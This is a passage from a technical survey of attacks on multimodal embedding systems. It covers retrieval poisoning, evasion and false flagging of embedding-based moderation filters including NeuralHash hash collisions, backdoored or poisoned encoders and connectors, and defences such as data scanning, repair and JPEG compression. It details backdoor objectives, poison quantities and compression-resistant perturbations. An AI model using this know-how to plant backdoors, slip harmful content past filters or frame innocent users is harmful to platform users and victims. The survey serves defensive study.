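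Rewording the question reduced retrieval by less than ten percentage points on most datasets, and an attacker who prepared for several wordings recovered the loss. Adapted attacks also passed a filter for unnatural text. The team did not test reranking, or searches that combine embeddings with methods such as keyword matching. These omissions matter because reranking weakened the altered images in Ha and colleagues' tests.

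### How realistic the assumptions are

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Knowledge of the questions | Access to the search encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, fake image | Image and caption | Exact question | None |
| Ha and colleagues, altered fake | Image and caption | Exact question | Parameters |
| Edemacu and Shokri | Caption | Exact question | None |
| Ju and colleagues | Image | Exact question and user's photograph | Parameters |
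| Yang and colleagues | Image and report | None, but a sample of the collection | Parameters or queries |
| *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* | Text | Exact question | Queries |

An attacker can often guess a user's question, such as what colours a popular chair comes in, but guessing the photograph submitted with it is much harder. The FAIRP attack still worked in 84.4% of cases when the question was reworded, but those tests kept the same photograph. A version that requires less knowledge of the exact query used 75 images to cover 25 groups of similar queries, and its average success rate was 51.6%. That test still favoured the attacker, because the images were built from the same pool of queries used to test them.

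**Knowledge of the encoder.** Ha and colleagues prepared their altered fakes on CLIP, but the fakes still roughly halved the retrieval of the right images on two other encoders. FAIRP's images reached the top three on a different encoder for only 3% of queries. Ha and colleagues' fakes showed the subject of the question, so they remained relevant even if the pixel changes stopped working, while FAIRP's images were unrelated to the question and depended entirely on those changes. FAIRP's attacker also needs the parameters of the service's captioning model, which a private service is unlikely to reveal.

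**Write access.** All these teams planted items in collections they had set up themselves, not in a live service. Unlike an online shop, a hospital's image archive normally doesn't accept contributions from strangers, so an attacker would need an insider, a break-in or a contaminated public dataset. Email is the easiest target because anyone can send a message. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* cites EchoLeak, a reported flaw through which a malicious email could extract private data without any action by the user.

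**Collection size.** Ha and colleagues' retrieval rates may not apply to a large service, because a planted image competes with few others in a collection of a few hundred. But a large collection isn't necessarily safer. Size had no observable effect on the attack across the 11 text datasets, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. The attack was less effective when several genuine documents closely matched the question. Questions about obscure subjects may therefore be the easiest to attack, even in a very large collection, because few genuine items can outrank a planted one.

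## Moderation filters that judge content by its embedding

Platforms that receive more uploads than people can check need software to decide which ones to block. Some of this software examines only an upload's embedding, or text that another model wrote about the upload. A corrupted embedding can therefore cause the filter to let harmful material through, or to wrongly flag harmless material or the person who posted it.

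Filters of this kind follow three designs:

- A concept filter flags an image if its embedding is close enough to that of a banned concept, such as nudity.
- A fingerprint filter turns an image into a short code, called a perceptual hash, and looks for that code on a list of known material. Similar images get similar codes.
- A text moderator reads a caption or transcript that another model produced and judges only the words.

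A concept filter can classify new images, while a fingerprint filter only detects copies of known ones. A text moderation filter never receives the image or sound the attacker altered.

### How a small shift causes a miss or a false alarm

A concept filter applies this rule:

flag the image if cos(e, cₖ) > τₖ for any banned concept k

Here e is the image's embedding, cₖ is the stored embedding of a concept, and τₖ is that concept's threshold. Correct matches between images and text score only a little higher than wrong ones, so each threshold has to be low and leaves little room for error.

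Suppose a filter has one banned concept and a threshold of 0.25. The numbers below are made up.

| Image | Alignment before | Verdict | Alignment after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful picture | 0.27 | flagged | 0.23 | passed |
| Family photo at a beach | 0.22 | passed | 0.26 | flagged |

In both cases, the vector has to turn by only about 2.4 degrees. Even the smallest pixel changes in the illusions experiments turned ImageBind embeddings much further.

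Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.21, the filter would catch the altered harmful picture but also flag the unaltered beach photo. At 0.28, it would let the altered beach photo through but miss the harmful picture even without alteration. If the filter checks for several banned concepts, exceeding any one threshold is enough to block even an innocent image, so a harmful image must stay below all of them to pass.

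### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The best-documented concept filter, now historical, is the checker that Stability AI released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It ran on each finished picture and blacked out any that broke the rule above. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code that the checker compared the picture's CLIP embedding with 17 stored concept vectors, each with its own threshold. If the picture was close to any of three further vectors, the checker became stricter by lowering the 17 thresholds.

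The developers had published the concepts as vectors, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues embedded a long list of candidate words, compared the results with the stored vectors and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. All 17 concerned sexual content, and the three special concepts stood for depictions of children. The checker had no vector for violence, so it let violent pictures through, including those of children. Some sexual images also passed, partly because a single vector has to summarise everything in a picture.

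The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 results, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". CLIP had apparently placed pictures of Trump near a sexual concept, which led the checker to block some of them. Fifteen results are too few to give a reliable error rate, but these errors occurred without anyone altering the images.

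Researchers still use the checker to evaluate generated images, though it is now a poor measure. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) used it as one of three classifiers. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three filters with human judgements of 400 generated images. The checker matched the human judgements on 59.0% of the images, compared with 89.2% for the Moderation API service. Some of that difference may come from the checker's narrow list of concepts.

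### Newer image filters

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight image filters, four of which used CLIP embeddings, on 10,146 images in 11 categories, including hate and spam. The main measure was the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect filter and falls when a filter misses unsafe images or flags safe ones. The Stable Diffusion checker covers only sexual images, on which it scored 0.833 for images from the web and 0.727 for AI-generated ones.

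The Q16 filter compares an image's CLIP embedding with two learned vectors, one for acceptable content and one for unacceptable content. It missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of safe ones. GPT-4V, an OpenAI chat model that accepts images, missed 14.4% of hateful images but wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe ones.

Even the lower false-alarm rate would be a serious problem on a large platform, where most uploads are harmless. If one upload in 100 were hateful, Q16 at these rates would wrongly flag about 24 harmless images for every hateful one it caught. The real ratio should be lower, because Qu and colleagues collected their images by searching for unsafe keywords, so even the safe ones probably looked suspicious. Their three annotators also agreed only moderately on which images were unsafe, which limits how well any filter could score.

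Qu and colleagues then added small adversarial changes to the images. When the attacker had the filter's parameters, the most vulnerable filters were those trained from scratch, without a pretrained encoder such as CLIP. But anyone can download a public encoder like CLIP and prepare an attack on the filters that use it.

Commercial services are harder to inspect. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, using simple edits that required no knowledge of the services and left the content recognisable. On a sample of 1,000 pornographic images, the most effective fixed edit changed 44% of Amazon's "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 8% of OpenAI's and 6% of Google's. Adjustable edits were more effective the more they were allowed to alter the picture.

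Amazon and Google don't disclose how their filters work, so the experiment can't show whether embeddings caused the errors. Alecci and colleagues also measured only how often the filters missed unsafe images, not how often an edit made a safe image look unsafe.

Moderation filters miss some harmful images because they don't check images for every kind of harm. OpenAI's service judges images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but its hate and harassment categories apply only to text. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) scored the UnsafeBench images with OpenAI's service and kept the highest-scoring unsafe images in each of the 11 categories. These averaged 0.33, compared with 0.0009 for the selected safe images. The unsafe average was probably low because the service doesn't check images for several of those categories. A developer who flagged only images scoring above 0.5 could miss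 many of the unsafe ones.

### NeuralHash and lists of known images

In August 2021, Apple announced a fingerprint filter called NeuralHash, which was meant to find known child sexual abuse images as users uploaded photographs to iCloud. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted it from a Mac and described how it works. A neural network turns the picture into an embedding z of 128 numbers. The system then computes 96 bits:

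bit i = 1 if bᵢ · z > 0, and 0 otherwise

Each bᵢ is a fixed direction that defines a plane through the embedding space, and each bit records which side of that plane the embedding is on. Moving an embedding across one plane changes one bit. To make two unrelated pictures match, an attacker has to alter one so that its embedding is on the same side of all 96 planes as the other's.

Struppek and colleagues altered 10,000 unrelated ImageNet pictures to match hashes on a stand-in list of 20,580 dog pictures. About 91% ended up with exactly the same hash as a picture on the list. The changes were often hard to notice, though some left visible patches of colour. In the opposite test, they changed at least one bit of every picture's hash with barely visible alterations, and could flip more than half the bits with a modest loss of quality.

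Apple (2021) planned for accidental false matches. In its own test, NeuralHash wrongly matched 3 of 100 million ordinary photographs with the list of abuse images. Apple assumed a much higher error rate, one in a million, and prevented its servers from reading anything until an account had about 30 matches. At the assumed rate, a library of 100,000 photographs would contain an average of 0.1 false matches, so reaching 30 by accident would be practically impossible. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at below one in a trillion.

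Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022). TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023) quotes a later letter in which a company director said Apple could not implement the plan without "imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

Dropping the filter harmed people in the images. Two women sued Apple in 2024, claiming that pictures of their childhood abuse had circulated on iCloud for years. They pointed to the abandoned NeuralHash plan and sought to represent about 2,680 victims, according to the Chinese news report *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (凤凰网, 2026). A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 and said that protecting children was a task for lawmakers, as reported in *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (BNN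 Bloomberg, 2026). A similar suit by West Virginia was still pending at the time.

Learned fingerprints remain vulnerable to attack, as *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed by testing eight of them. Attackers who knew the system got 98.6% of altered copies past detection, and attackers without access to the model's internals succeeded 20.6% of the time. The team's defence cut those rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. It compares several slightly noisy versions of the original and the suspected copy, and makes a small protective change to the original before the platform publishes it. The protective change suits a photographer's copyrighted work but can't help with abuse images that are already circulating without it.

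### False flags as an attack

Apple's one-in-a-trillion estimate covers only accidental matches, so it doesn't apply when an attacker forges 30 matching pictures and gets them into someone's iCloud library. Struppek and colleagues warned that attackers could frame innocent people this way, or flood the system with false alarms.

They also described how a government could alter photographs that appeal to its opponents, spread them on social media and use the resulting matches to identify people who saved them. Apple had promised to list only fingerprints that child safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had submitted independently. That rule makes it harder to add a protest photograph to the list, but it doesn't stop someone from altering a protest photograph to match an abuse image already listed.

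According to the blog Educated Guesswork, Apple's system also kept the list secret, required a second fingerprint to confirm each match, and had a person look at the pictures before Apple reported anyone. Secrecy is the weakest of these safeguards, because someone who has an image that is probably on the list can compute its hash. The second fingerprint is harder to fool, because the forged picture would have to match on two different systems. Struppek and colleagues attacked only the hash, so their 91% figure doesn't measure the share of innocent people Apple would have reported.

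Human review should stop most false reports, since a reviewer would see a landscape or a protest march instead of abuse. But a stranger would still have looked at someone's private pictures. Human review also gives no protection if the organisation running it is looking for protesters.

An attacker might instead tamper with the list. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that someone could delete entries, so that known material passes, or add innocent ones. It recommends human checks wherever a false match would have serious consequences.

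False matches also happen without an attacker. *MONET* (2026) removed duplicates from a collection of training images, first using an older kind of fingerprint that doesn't rely on a neural network. This fingerprint gave nearly identical codes to unrelated pictures, such as different products on a white background. *MONET* used a learned embedding for a second pass.

### Moderators that read only a caption or transcript

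*Forgive or forget* (2026) describes a text moderator for an audio search engine. One model transcribes the speech in each clip that the search finds, and a text classifier then checks the transcript without receiving the audio. If the classifier labels the words toxic, the system removes the clip from the results.

A text moderator can work perfectly and still make the wrong decision if the transcript or caption it reads is wrong. Parekh's attack made a captioning model insert words the attacker chose, and in the illusions experiments PandaGPT described altered images of ordinary streets as dangerous. A moderator that read those descriptions would flag a harmless street. An attacker needs less control to get harmful material through, because any harmless description will do. Neither experiment included a moderator, so these effects on moderation are inferred from attacks on the captioning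 step.

An accurate transcript can also mislead a moderation filter. It leaves out groans, threatening tones and gunshots, so violations can pass. It also keeps risky words but drops the laughter or the scene that made them harmless, so innocent videos get flagged. In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe both errors at TikTok, where they developed a moderation model that takes sound directly as input.

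The comparison of transcripts with direct audio used about 163,000 samples from more than 100 regions. The score measures how well a model finds violations without raising false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, while random flagging would score about 0.12 for sexual violations and 0.08 for violent ones.

| What the model received | Sexual violations | Violent violations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
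| Audio, with the rest of the model unchanged | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Audio, with the whole model retrained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

The improvement on sexual violations is substantial, but more than half of it came from retraining. The improvement on violent content is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Better transcription didn't solve the problem either. Given the same amount of training, a model trained mainly to recognise words made fewer transcription errors than one trained more broadly on sounds and questions about them, but it scored lower at detecting sexual violations (0.459, compared with 0.565 for the broader model).

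*AudioGuard* (2026) keeps the transcript filter and adds a separate filter for sound, which produced most of the improvement on harms that words don't convey. *AOR-Bench* (2026) addresses the opposite error with test recordings whose words seem harmful alone but are harmless given the background. Both studies concern ordinary recordings, but an attacker who knows that a platform checks only transcripts could look for harmful sounds that don't appear in them, without corrupting an embedding.

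### What limits the harm

Platforms can use several filters in sequence, but the effect depends on how the platform combines their verdicts. Suppose two filters make independent errors, and each misses 30% of harmful items and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful items missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 30% | 10% |
| Block if either flags the item | 9% | 19% |
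| Block only if both flag it | 51% | 1% |

Apple applied the last rule with its second fingerprint. That rule protects innocent users but lets more material through. Researchers who combine Q16 with NudeNet, a nudity detector, usually follow the "either" rule. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 score of only 0.665 for that pair. An attack that transfers between encoders would make the errors less independent, so the real benefit could be smaller than the benefit shown in the table.

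Human review mainly corrects false flags, because reviewers usually see only what the filter has flagged. User reports can catch content the filter missed, but only after someone has seen it, and a private photo library has no other viewers to report it.

On large platforms, people review only a small share of moderation decisions. In a report on moderation in Europe, which Ye and colleagues cite, TikTok counted about 112 million removals in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without human review. It also reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were confirmed as correct. If that rate applied to all the unreviewed removals, about 2.5 million of them would have been mistakes. The figures don't show how much harmful material stayed up, or whether anyone caused the mistakes deliberately.

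Independent evidence is also scarce for private messages. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers a temporary law that lets message services scan for child abuse material. In his critique, *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a campaigner against such scanning, quotes the Commission's admission that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate.

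None of these studies documents an attacker using altered files to get innocent people flagged on a live platform, or measures how often altered material gets past a live platform's filter. Successful evasion would be hard to count because the platform doesn't know what its filter missed. False flags should be easier to study. A platform could check whether a different encoder gives very different scores to the files behind successful appeals, but it would have to keep those files and let researchers see them.

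## Encoders that are compromised before anyone uses them

An attacker who corrupts the encoder itself, or a component attached to it, can affect applications that nobody has written yet.

### BadEncoder's two aims

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes an attacker who takes a clean image encoder, trains it further and shares the result. The attacker might be the original provider or someone who republishes a well-known model. They choose a task to sabotage (such as recognising traffic signs), a target class (such as "stop sign") and a trigger (such as a white square in the corner of the image). They also need a set of unlabelled images and at least one ordinary picture of the target class, called the reference.

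The extra training has two aims. The encoder should embed any image with the trigger close to the reference, and it should embed everything else as before. If f is the clean encoder, f′ the altered one, r the reference and x ⊕ e an image x with the trigger e added, the attacker maximises the average of

cos(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)) + cos(f′(r), f(r)) + cos(f′(x), f(x))

The first term pulls triggered images towards the reference. The second keeps the reference where the clean encoder put it, and the third does the same for ordinary images. In one test, removing the second term cut the attack's success from 99.7% to 59.2%. Removing the third cut the classifier's accuracy from 76% to 50%. It also cut the attack's success to 9%, because the classifier no longer classified the reference correctly.

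A developer who downloads f′ trains a classifier φ on clean, correctly labelled images. φ correctly learns to associate embeddings near f(r) with stop signs. A triggered image also has an embedding close to f(r), so φ classifies it as a stop sign. Training on clean data can't prevent this, because the attack relies on that correct association.

The attack's success depends heavily on the reference image. One photograph of a truck gave a success rate of 99.7%, while two others, which the classifier didn't recognise as trucks, gave 11.6% and 0.2%. Using all three gave 99.2%, so the attacker doesn't have to know in advance which one will work.

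Jia and colleagues attacked two public encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and one from Google. The table shows how often the classifiers gave the target label to images with the trigger, and how accurate they were on ordinary images.

| Encoder and classifier | Task | Target label, clean encoder | Target label, altered encoder | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, altered encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
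| Google, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 5.5% | 98.9% | 76.5% | 78.4% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 5.4% | 99.3% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | Ten kinds of object | 10.0% | 99.8% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 2.0% | 99.8% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Ten kinds of object | 10.1% | 99.96% | 94.6% | 92.8% |

A single encoder can carry several backdoors. When one encoder was given three triggers for three different tasks, the attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. However, the triggers were easy to see. In the tests on Google's encoder, the white square covered about 5% of the image.

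### Poisoning the data an encoder learns from

An attacker who can't distribute a corrupted encoder may still be able to influence the data that someone else's encoder is trained on, because nobody reviews most of the image–caption pairs that developers collect from the web. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured how many malicious pairs are enough to compromise an encoder.

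The simpler attack makes the model misclassify one particular image. The attacker publishes copies of the image with captions that name the wrong class. Training could match the image to a false caption by moving either one's embedding. The attacker wants the image's embedding to move, so they use many different captions, which makes moving the image easier than moving all the captions. Poisoning three of 3 million training pairs (0.0001%) made the model assign the attacker's chosen label to the image 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible labels.

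A backdoor takes more poisoned image-caption pairs because it has to work on any image. The attacker adds the same small patch to many different pictures and gives them captions that name the target. When about 300 pairs were poisoned, or 0.01% of the data, the patch changed the zero-shot label to the target half the time. Images with the patch had an average similarity to one another of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy.

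At the same rate of 0.01%, an attacker would have to poison 40,000 of CLIP's 400 million training pairs, but the number of poisoned pairs may matter more than the rate. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, 300 poisoned pairs produced about as strong a backdoor in a dataset of 3 million pairs as in one of 50,000. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs. The researchers lacked the resources to test larger datasets. They also found larger models easier to backdoor than smaller ones.

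Attackers can get bad pairs into a dataset partly because many public datasets are lists of links, and someone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures behind its links. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, by Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), repeated the patch attack with "banana" as the target and reached 100% success at the 0.01% rate, so 50% isn't an upper limit.

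Poisoning can also affect searches that contain no trigger. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, training the existing model further on a smaller dataset. They added 125 pairs (0.08% of that dataset) that matched captions about sheep with one picture of an aeroplane. Afterwards, 92.8% of new searches about sheep returned that picture in the top five, compared with 3.2% in a baseline that used randomly chosen texts. In a second version, which used many aeroplane pictures, 86.4% of the searches returned aeroplane pictures that the model had never seen in training. Overall search quality hardly changed, because few searches were about sheep.

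Most later work still poisons images, but *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) shows that attackers can also poison the captions.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Many developers fine-tune an encoder for their own task, which can erase a backdoor. One older attack's success rate fell from 99% to zero when the developer retrained every layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that fine-tuning activates instead.

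The attacker guesses the developer's task and collects similar data. They fine-tune several copies of the encoder and search for a trigger that does nothing in the original but works in the copies. They then train the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together, so that both rely on the same internal features. Finally, they train the encoder to ignore the trigger, then release it.

On a ResNet encoder used to classify satellite images, the trigger produced the target label "parking lot" for 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards, even though the developer's data were clean. When the attacker and the developer used different collections of satellite images, the trigger changed the predicted label to the target for 87% of other images on the ResNet and 49% on a CLIP model.

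The attacker has to guess the developer's task fairly closely. A backdoor prepared on photographs of house numbers succeeded only 0.04% of the time after the developer fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits, even though both sets of images had the same ten labels.

Whether a backdoor works also depends on which part of the encoder an application uses. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work on a zero-shot classifier but not on a classifier trained on the same encoder's embeddings. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) argues more generally that a backdoor in CLIP's image encoder may carry over to applications that reuse its image embeddings but not to those that score images against text. A high success rate on one application therefore doesn't show that every other application is exposed.

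Captioners can inherit backdoors too. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tests its proposed detector on an attack called BadVision. When the trigger is present, the backdoored encoder is meant to make a language model mention a plane, as in "The image features a large airplane parked on a runway". For someone who can't see the picture, this would have the same effect as the altered images described earlier, but the attacker wouldn't have to optimise each image separately.

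### Connectors between encoders and language models

Many assistants combine a public encoder with a public language model. A small network called a connector translates the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. In one version of LLaVA, the connector has about 21 million parameters, far less than 1% of the language model's size. A developer could download the encoder and the language model from their official sources and still get a tampered connector from someone else.

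In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained connectors to link a small region of the vector space to the sentence "This is a backdoor". They used a single image, sound or text, along with 49 variations of it and 450 clean examples. They then altered ordinary inputs, including ones in other modalities, so that their vectors landed in that region. The table shows how often PandaGPT produced the full sentence.

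| Backdoor planted with | Triggered by an image | Triggered by a sound |
|---|---|---|
| An image | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| A sound | 74.5% | 99.8% |
| A text | 92.5% | 95.0% |

The connector never produced the sentence for unaltered inputs. A service that accepts only sound could contain a backdoor that someone planted with a picture. The team also reports high rates for text triggers, but it altered the text's embedding directly and didn't find words that would produce that altered embedding.

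The backdoor accounts for only part of these success rates. The attacker still has to alter each input, by up to 32/255 for images, and use a matching prompt. When Wang and colleagues optimised inputs against an untampered connector, 81.5% of images and 98.5% of sounds produced the same sentence. The backdoor therefore made image attacks more reliable but barely helped with sound.

*Under the Skin* (2026) starts with a backdoor triggered by a word. Its attack works backwards through the vision encoder to find an image whose embedding matches the trigger word's, so an image can activate a backdoor planted in text.

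### Encoders for sound

Audio applications also share encoders. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026), a study of altered sounds, lists the encoders used by five research systems. Two of these systems, ClapCap and Audio Flamingo 1, use the same public encoder without retraining it. If someone had tampered with that encoder, both could inherit the fault.

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, tested this kind of inheritance on a pipeline that transcribes speech and identifies the speaker's gender, age and emotion. They poisoned between 5% and 7.5% of the training recordings with the sound of a typewriter key. In the full pipeline, the click made the system report an angry speaker 93.7% of the time and produce a false transcript 99.2% of the time. They then put the poisoned encoder into a new pipeline and trained the other parts on clean data. The emotion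 backdoor still succeeded 63.5% of the time, but the transcription, gender and age backdoors failed.

The team's explanation is that clean training contradicts a false transcript completely, whereas a recording can plausibly sound either frightened or angry. Even the clean pipeline identified emotions correctly only 61% of the time. The results probably also differ from BadEncoder's because Jia and colleagues explicitly trained their encoder to place triggered images where a clean classifier would misclassify them, while Fortier and colleagues reused an encoder from a poisoned pipeline.

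*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a speech backdoor triggered by a particular person's natural voice, with no added sound. The attacker tampers with the speech model during fine-tuning, using as little as two minutes of the person's speech, and needs no access afterwards. The backdoor worked 90.2% of the time on Whisper-medium and 97.0% on Parakeet, and other speakers triggered it in at most 1.7% of cases. Defences that look for an added trigger won't detect this backdoor because the audio contains none, and a transcript doesn't record whose voice it was.

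### Finding poisoned pairs before training

A simple filter discards pairs whose image and caption don't match. Yang and colleagues used a separate CLIP model to measure the match, and the filter removed the effect of their sheep and aeroplane pairs. An attacker can evade the filter by adding the patch only to pictures whose captions already name the target. This attack succeeded 95% of the time on a ResNet in tests by Huang and colleagues.

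Huang and colleagues look for isolated embeddings instead. They train a model on the suspect data, embed the images and compare the embeddings in random batches of 1,024. Poisoned images lie close to each other and far from everything else. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch rarely contains two of them, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are clean and unusually distant.

On a ResNet, the best detectors ranked a random poisoned pair above a random clean one at least 97% of the time for every attack, and 99.86% of the time for the basic patch. Even that was not accurate enough to isolate the poisoned pairs. Only about 230 of the dataset's roughly 2.3 million pairs were poisoned, and an average poisoned pair had about 3,200 clean ones ranked above it. The team therefore removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and retrained the model. Most attacks then succeeded less than 1% of the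 time, with little loss of accuracy.

The scan took 15 minutes on four processors, but the team first had to train a model on the suspect data, which took about 100 processor-hours. Retraining on the cleaned data took about as long. Detection was less reliable on a vision transformer, falling to a low of about 71% when the attacker kept accurate captions, although that attack succeeded only 19% of the time on the transformer. The team recommends scanning with a ResNet and then training whatever model the developer wants.

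The scan also found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, apparently included by accident. The team searched for a matching trigger in a public OpenCLIP model trained on a related dataset and found a pattern that worked on 98.9% of test images. They conclude that the model has an unintentional backdoor, which is plausible. But a successful search is weak evidence, because Xu and colleagues got their "hen" pattern from a public CLIP model that nobody had tampered with.

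### Repairing an encoder

Someone who receives a finished encoder usually can't scan its training data, but may be able to train it further on clean data. Further training worked well against early attacks. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned model, the share of searches for sheep that returned an aeroplane in the top ten results fell from 93.6% to 3.2% after only 6,400 clean pairs.

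*CleanCLIP* (2023) adds a second objective that trains on images and captions separately, which weakens false links between a trigger and a caption. The defender doesn't need to know the target label or the type of backdoor. *CleanCLIP* also reports that ordinary fine-tuning on labelled images made backdoors ineffective, and warns that attackers might design backdoors to withstand its defence.

Poison-then-Hide used fine-tuning, normally a repair, to activate the attack. Jin and colleagues tried several repairs on their fine-tuned satellite classifier, then trained it on clean data again.

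| Repair | Attack success after repair | After further clean training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | – |
| Removing neurons that clean images rarely activate | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| Imitating a clean encoder | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| Imitating a pruned encoder | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Removing neurons also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%, and further training restored the accuracy but also much of the backdoor. Imitating a clean encoder worked best, but a developer who already has a trustworthy encoder could often use it instead. With a newer method, MARTINI, the attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time after clean fine-tuning. The connector that Wang and colleagues had backdoored with an image still responded to 81% of altered images and 99% of altered sounds after 20 rounds of clean training.

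Detectors that inspect a finished model also did badly. DECREE flagged none of the backdoored encoders. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five fine-tuned models but identified the wrong classes as suspicious.

The exception was *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which tries to reconstruct the trigger using images unrelated to the developer's task. It was built for CLIP classifiers whose learned text prompts an attacker has tampered with. After Jin and colleagues adapted it to their setting, it flagged all five of their backdoored CLIP models. Repair then reduced the attack's success rate to 2.15% and kept accuracy at 95.07%. CLIP-Inspector works only on CLIP models, and the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

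These repairs require access to the model. A company that only sends images to a commercial encoder can't retrain it. Even a company that has the model would need to recompute its stored embeddings if the repair noticeably changed the encoder's output.

### How this differs from altering an input

Poisoning training data takes the least skill, since anyone who can publish pictures and captions may get them into a web dataset. But the attacker can't choose who collects them and may wait years for a model to appear. Distributing a backdoored encoder or connector gives the attacker much more control if developers trust the source enough to download it. An attacker who manipulates inputs after the model is deployed doesn't have to poison data or distribute a model, but needs the encoder's parameters, many queries or a similar model to practise on.

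Once a backdoor is in place, it can be easy to use. A trigger such as a white square requires no calculation, and the attacker could give it to accomplices who know nothing about the encoder. A trigger might also work when printed on a label, in which case it could affect photographs that people take themselves. Carlini and Terzis found that patches could work anywhere in an image if they were placed randomly in the poisoned training images, but they added the patches digitally and didn't photograph printed ones.

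Deleting an adversarial illusion ends that attack, but a backdoor lasts as long as anyone uses the encoder, and poisoned data can affect every model trained on it. Embedding the original files again with the same encoder doesn't help.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because the test images don't contain the trigger, and BadEncoder trains the encoder to treat images without the trigger normally. These tests also miss poisoning aimed at one image or one search topic, which changes too few results to affect an average. A compromised encoder can even score higher than a clean one. In BadEncoder's tests on house numbers, classifiers built on a clean encoder were 58.5% accurate, while those built on backdoored versions reached about 69%, probably because the attacker's extra training improved the embeddings for that task.

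## Cleaning and checking inputs before they are embedded

Most of the attacks on images and sounds rely on small changes that people hardly notice. A service can try to destroy those changes before it embeds a file, or look for signs of them and reject the file. Neither approach requires retraining the encoder. Many of these defences work well against attackers who don't expect them, but an attacker who knows the defence can often design an attack that gets past it.

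### JPEG compression

JPEG compression represents each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the fine ones heavily. People rarely notice the loss, but an illusion may depend on the lost detail. In the illusions paper, Zhang and colleagues first compressed ordinary illusions, then built new ones designed to survive compression.

To build perturbations that survive compression, the attacker includes the compression step in the optimisation. Rounding is an obstacle because a slightly different value usually rounds to the same number, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The team replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient. The table shows how often the attacker's label ranked first with a perturbation bound of 16/255.

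| Image | ImageBind success | ImageBind alignment | AudioCLIP success | AudioCLIP alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary illusion | 100% | 0.77 | 100% | 0.50 |
| The same, after JPEG | 5% | 0.17 | 27% | 0.07 |
| JPEG-resistant illusion | 72% | 0.36 | 98% | 0.23 |
| The same, after JPEG | 88% | 0.40 | 94% | 0.21 |

JPEG compression still weakens the attack, because illusions made to resist it reach only about half the alignment of ordinary ones. That is enough to mislead a classifier, but generators usually need closer alignment. Compression might therefore protect a generator better than a classifier, though Zhang and colleagues tested the resistant illusions only on classification.

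Sawai and Zhou applied JPEG compression to images made with GapAttack, which they had not adapted to survive compression. On ImageBind, GapAttack's best captioning success rate fell from 56% to 35%, while the alignment-only attack's best rate fell from 48% to 31%. Averaged over five levels of alignment, both attacks still succeeded about 23% of the time after compression, so GapAttack had lost most of its advantage. So many attacks probably survived because Sawai and Zhou allowed perturbations of up to 32/255 and defined a successful caption loosely.

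### Comparing a file with altered copies

Mirroring a picture of a dog or slightly changing its colours should barely change its embedding, because the picture still shows a dog. The changes that create an illusion are tuned to exact pixel values, so these edits disrupt them. A consistency check embeds the file and several altered copies, then flags the file if the embeddings differ too much.

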